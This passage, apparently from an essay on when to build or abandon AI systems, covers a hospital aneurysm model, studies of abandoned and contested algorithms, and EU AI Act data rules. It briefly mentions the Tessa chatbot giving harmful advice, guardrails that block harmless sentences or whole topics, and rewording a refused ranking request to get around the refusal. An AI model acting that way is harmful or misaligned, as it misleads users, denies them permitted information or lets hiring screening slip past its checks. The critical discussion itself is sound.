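| No test would reveal failure | No. The team could test on further scans | Yes, for calls that nobody followed up |
| Correction has failed | No. Better labels fixed the problem | Unknown |

The aneurysm team asked for 1,000 examinations and spent several months sorting them before anyone could mark the aorta on them. After nine months, the model for the abdomen found 91% of aneurysms and correctly cleared 95% of the scans without one. The chest was harder, and the team found that the annotators had left out parts of the aorta. It retrained them and collected a new batch, which took another three months, and the new model found 96% of aneurysms. The team then ran the software on 1,000 more past cases.

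Lu, Strout and colleagues don't report accuracy by sex or ethnicity, so they haven't shown that their aneurysm model is fair. Sex is an obvious thing to check, because women's aortas are normally narrower than men's. Another of their projects shows how easily such a model can go wrong. The scans for a stroke detector came from two manufacturers' machines, and 95% of the model's positive predictions were for scans from the more common manufacturer. But the hospital has its patients' records and can look for problems like this. The aneurysm model processes images rather than text, but the same conditions apply to language models.

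In child welfare, an agency learns of maltreatment only if someone reports it and a caseworker investigates. Families who come into contact with officials more often will have more on record, whether or not they treat their children worse. When staff dismiss a call because it has a low risk score, nobody finds out whether the score was wrong. The agency could investigate a random sample of the calls it would normally dismiss, but that means sending caseworkers to families without good cause, and few parents would feel free to refuse. A language model that read the caller's words would have more information than a statistical score uses, but its training data would still lack outcomes for the dismissed calls.

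Human call screeners lack those outcomes too. If the score isn't built, they still have to decide which calls to follow up, using their own judgement and whatever biases it has.

### What makes organisations stop

In practice, few organisations seem to decide by such conditions. Chappidi and Singh studied abandoned systems in two ways. They first searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 143 entries, the field recording the organisation's response contained words such as "suspension" or "scrapped". An AI system had actually been abandoned in 91 of these, dating from 2016 to 2025.

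Organisations stopped 77 of the 91 systems only after deployment. They dropped about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases, including discrimination in 41 and privacy or security in 41.

They then surveyed people who design, build, commission or monitor AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. (They also described 23 projects that they considered justified.) The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason, with a range where the paper's text and summary table disagree.

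| Reason | Incident database (91) | Survey, abandoned (12) | Survey, continued (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback or protest | 45–48 | 6 | 2 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 | 0 |
| Development problems | 23–26 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3–10 | 8 | 1 |

The two columns of abandoned systems differ mainly because of how the cases were found. People add a system to an incident database when it has caused a public controversy, so a project that a team quietly drops after three months of bad results doesn't appear there. The 77 late abandonments therefore don't show that most AI projects stop late. In the survey, respondents placed only one of the 12 abandoned systems at the deployment stage, and half had ended by the data collection stage. But the respondents were 28 volunteers recruited through professional networks,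 so the survey can't establish how common abandonment is at any stage.

Four of the surveyed projects had trouble obtaining ground truth, the correct answers used to train or test a model. One aimed to identify workplaces with a high risk of labour abuses. The respondent thought news reports or a list of vessels known for illegal fishing might serve as a proxy, but the team stopped while it was still turning the problem into something a model could predict. Two of the others, including a system for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users, got well past the data stage before being abandoned. Their teams had either gone ahead despite the problem or not recognised it in time.

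Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build. Published guides may not have helped much. Chappidi and Singh cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that most responsible AI toolkits assume that someone has already made that decision.

If, as the survey suggests, money and technical trouble stop more early projects than ethics does, an engineer who wants to stop a project over fairness could say in a meeting what it would cost to collect the missing data, test the model on each group and keep testing it after launch. Chappidi and Singh recommend making these costs explicit from the start. They mention Alpaca, a Stanford University language model that critics accused of spreading misinformation. In its public statement about withdrawing the model, the university discussed the cost of keeping it running.

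### What late abandonment leaves behind

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 public campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States, that had enough documentation to reconstruct a timeline. In 24 cases, the owner had abandoned the system by the time of the study. The researchers counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so the 24 include some that remained in use elsewhere.

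The campaigns tended to go through six phases, sometimes more than once or in a different order. Someone discovered the system or its harm, critics gathered evidence, the criticism spread, the owner responded, someone decided to abandon the system, and the organisation wound it down. Discovery can take a long time. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing system for more than a year before the public knew about it.

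Consumer products were shut down faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know the systems exist. Users of Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, could post its harmful advice online. By contrast, people in Idaho whose home care was cut by an algorithm had to go to court. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

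In most of the cases where an organisation ended a system it had already deployed, it didn't reconsider earlier decisions. Employers didn't reread rejected CVs, and child welfare agencies didn't reopen closed investigations. Among the exceptions, British exam boards replaced grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

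A product may also stay in use after one customer drops it. PredPol, a predictive policing company, changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its software, and it had contracts with dozens of other cities.

These cases don't show how often campaigns succeed, because Johnson and colleagues picked them for their variety and documentation. But they are a strong argument for deciding early, and they give some reason to publish plans before deployment. When Missouri proposed an algorithm for allocating home care, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses fill out assessments for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate the algorithm's effects in advance.

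### The costs of not building

Deciding not to build a tool can also hurt people. Mun and colleagues asked members of the public about the effects of not developing various AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh, people disliked the idea of using technology for its own sake but also feared losing the benefits of some tools. The farmer in Rustenburg who diagnoses sick plants with an app in Setswana would be worse off if the app's makers had waited for perfect data.

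In an invented example, a team is deciding whether to build a language model for 1,000 people who need legal advice in a language that few lawyers speak. The available advisers can help 300 of them and give 5% of those people wrong advice. The model could answer all 1,000 but would be wrong 15% of the time.

| Arrangement | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers only | 285 | 15 | 700 |
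| Model for everyone | 850 | 150 | 0 |
| Advisers for 300, model for 700 | 880 | 120 | 0 |

Compared with advisers alone, using the model for everyone gives 565 more people the right advice and 135 more people the wrong advice. The model is worth using unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good (565/135 ≈ 4.2). The harm is probably below that threshold for help with a library form, but may well be above it for the deadline to appeal against deportation. Keeping the advisers and using the model only for people they don't advise is better than using it for everyone, and raises the threshold to about 5.7.

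The calculation depends on knowing the model's 15% error rate. A team with no test data in that language might guess 15% when the true rate is 40%. Of the 700 people the advisers can't reach, 280 would then get wrong advice and 420 would get right advice. The threshold would fall to 1.5, and most careful people would refuse to release the model for serious legal questions. Missing test data should therefore weigh more heavily than missing training data, because a team can sometimes make up for poor training data but can't tell whether it has without a test.

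The comparison should also include the current system. Human decisions may be biased, slow or arbitrary, and perhaps nobody has measured them. If a company holds software to a standard that its own recruiters have never met, it may protect an unfair process. But software can apply one mistake to every applicant, whereas 50 recruiters will make different ones. Some buyers also want software because they consider human staff too kind. Johnson and colleagues cite promoters of automation who complained that leasing agents or nurses had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut hours of care.

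A rule against building where data are scarce could repeat the neglect that made them scarce. Lu, Strout and colleagues write that most proposals at their hospitals fail at the first assessment, commonly because the data are too few or not good enough. A project may also get low priority because it concerns a rare condition. Each rejection can be sensible, but together they leave people with rare conditions without tools. An organisation that turns down such a project should consider using some of the money it saved to collect the data.

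The other main objection to not building is that people will use general-purpose models in the domain anyway. If a company declines to build a hiring tool, a manager can still paste 60 CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. Nobody will have tested the chatbot for screening candidates, and the company may never find out that it was used. A company that decides not to build a tool may also buy one instead. Several of Chappidi and Singh's respondents said it was cheaper or easier for their organisations to outsource the work.

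This objection is strong against a team that declines to build and then ignores the subject, but it is a weaker reason to build. An official tool makes the practice routine and gives its scores an authority that one manager's experiment doesn't have. A company that doesn't build the tool can still forbid the practice, check whether staff are doing it and test the chatbot they are most likely to use. A dedicated tool would be preferable if its makers could show that it was less biased than the chatbot, but they would need the missing test data to do so.

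### Less than a full system

A team that can't build everything it planned can often narrow the purpose to the part for which it has good data. The aneurysm team started with the abdomen, where the aorta is mostly straight, and dealt with the chest later. An employer that can't predict who will do well in a job might still use a language model to answer applicants' questions about the application form, where staff can check every answer against the rules. People may gradually use the narrow tool for more than its intended purpose, so the team should block inputs it hasn't tested and log attempts to enter them.

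The developer of a general-purpose model can have it refuse some requests, and should define those requests by the decision at stake rather than the group mentioned. A model that declines to rank job applicants treats everyone alike, but one that declines to discuss transgender people cuts them off from information, as the guardrails that flagged so many harmless sentences might do. Refusals are also fairly easy to get around. A user whose request to rank applicants is refused may instead ask for a summary of each applicant's weaknesses.

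Leaving the decision to a person can help too. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which social workers reduced disparities in outcomes by overriding scores for child welfare calls. Staff need time, authority to disagree, and information that the model didn't have. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case and whose manager questions every override will mostly approve the model's recommendations. The team can measure how often staff disagree with the model and, if some outcomes are known, whether they are right when they do.

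If the outcomes will eventually be known, the team can run the model without showing anyone its predictions, then compare them with what happened. Some of the hospital team's projects go through a stage like this, which the team calls shadow inference, where the model receives live data but doesn't influence treatment. This works for an aneurysm that a doctor later measures, but not for rejected job applicants, because no one finds out how they would have done in the job.

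Finally, a team can wait and write down what would change its mind. Chappidi and Singh recommend this because abandoned projects often come back. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh's respondents gave conditions for returning such as "more time" and staff with more capacity. Those would make a project easier but wouldn't supply missing ground truth. The respondent on labour abuses gave a more useful condition, a close partnership with front-line organisations, which might have the evidence the team lacked.

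A good condition for reconsidering specifies the missing evidence. For a hiring tool it might read: "Reconsider when we have job outcomes for at least 700 people in each group, all of whom agreed to this use. Until then, recruiters decide without a score. Review in two years." The figure of 700 is based on the number of cases needed to detect a gap between error rates of 10% and 15%. The entry also covers how decisions will be made in the meantime, which organisations tend to forget. When courts struck down algorithms for allocating care in the United States, officials had to scramble to set up another process.

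### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. They include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and many medical devices. Article 10 covers the data that providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, use to train and test them. A provider must:

- keep track of where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them;
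- state what it assumes the data measure;
- assess whether enough suitable data are available;
- examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them;
- identify gaps that stand in the way of compliance, and how it can address them.

The datasets must also be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative. They must be as complete and free of errors as possible, and they must suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

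Under Article 10, a provider that finds a serious gap in its data and can't close it will struggle to show that the data are sufficiently representative. Without that evidence, it can't sell the system for its intended purpose in the EU once the rules apply, though the article doesn't require anyone to abandon a project. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define how to look for bias, so providers can't be sure how much evidence regulators will want.

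The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
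| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 10, though discrimination law would still apply. The exemption for high-risk systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030.

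A chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone might use it to choose employees. A company that turns one into a system for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties. The amended Article 25 normally requires the original maker to help by supplying technical documentation and information about known limitations. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system.

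Testing for bias often requires sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories", which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias in exceptional cases. The European Union has since replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems and models. It allows this wider group to use the data but does not require them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so providers can start testing before their duties under Article 10 begin.

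The use must be strictly necessary, and several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects them with up-to-date security, and controls and documents who sees them.
- It doesn't pass them to anyone else or give others access.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
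- It records why it needed them.

Synthetic data are often inadequate because they can make a biased model look fair, but a team should record its evidence for this. The ban on access by others seems to prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. A team that deletes its test data after correcting a bias, as the deletion rule requires, may have to collect new data to check the next version of its model.

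A project that pays volunteers for new data may be able to avoid these limits. Data protection law separately allows a team to use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, and volunteers can agree at the start to let the team keep their data for testing later versions.
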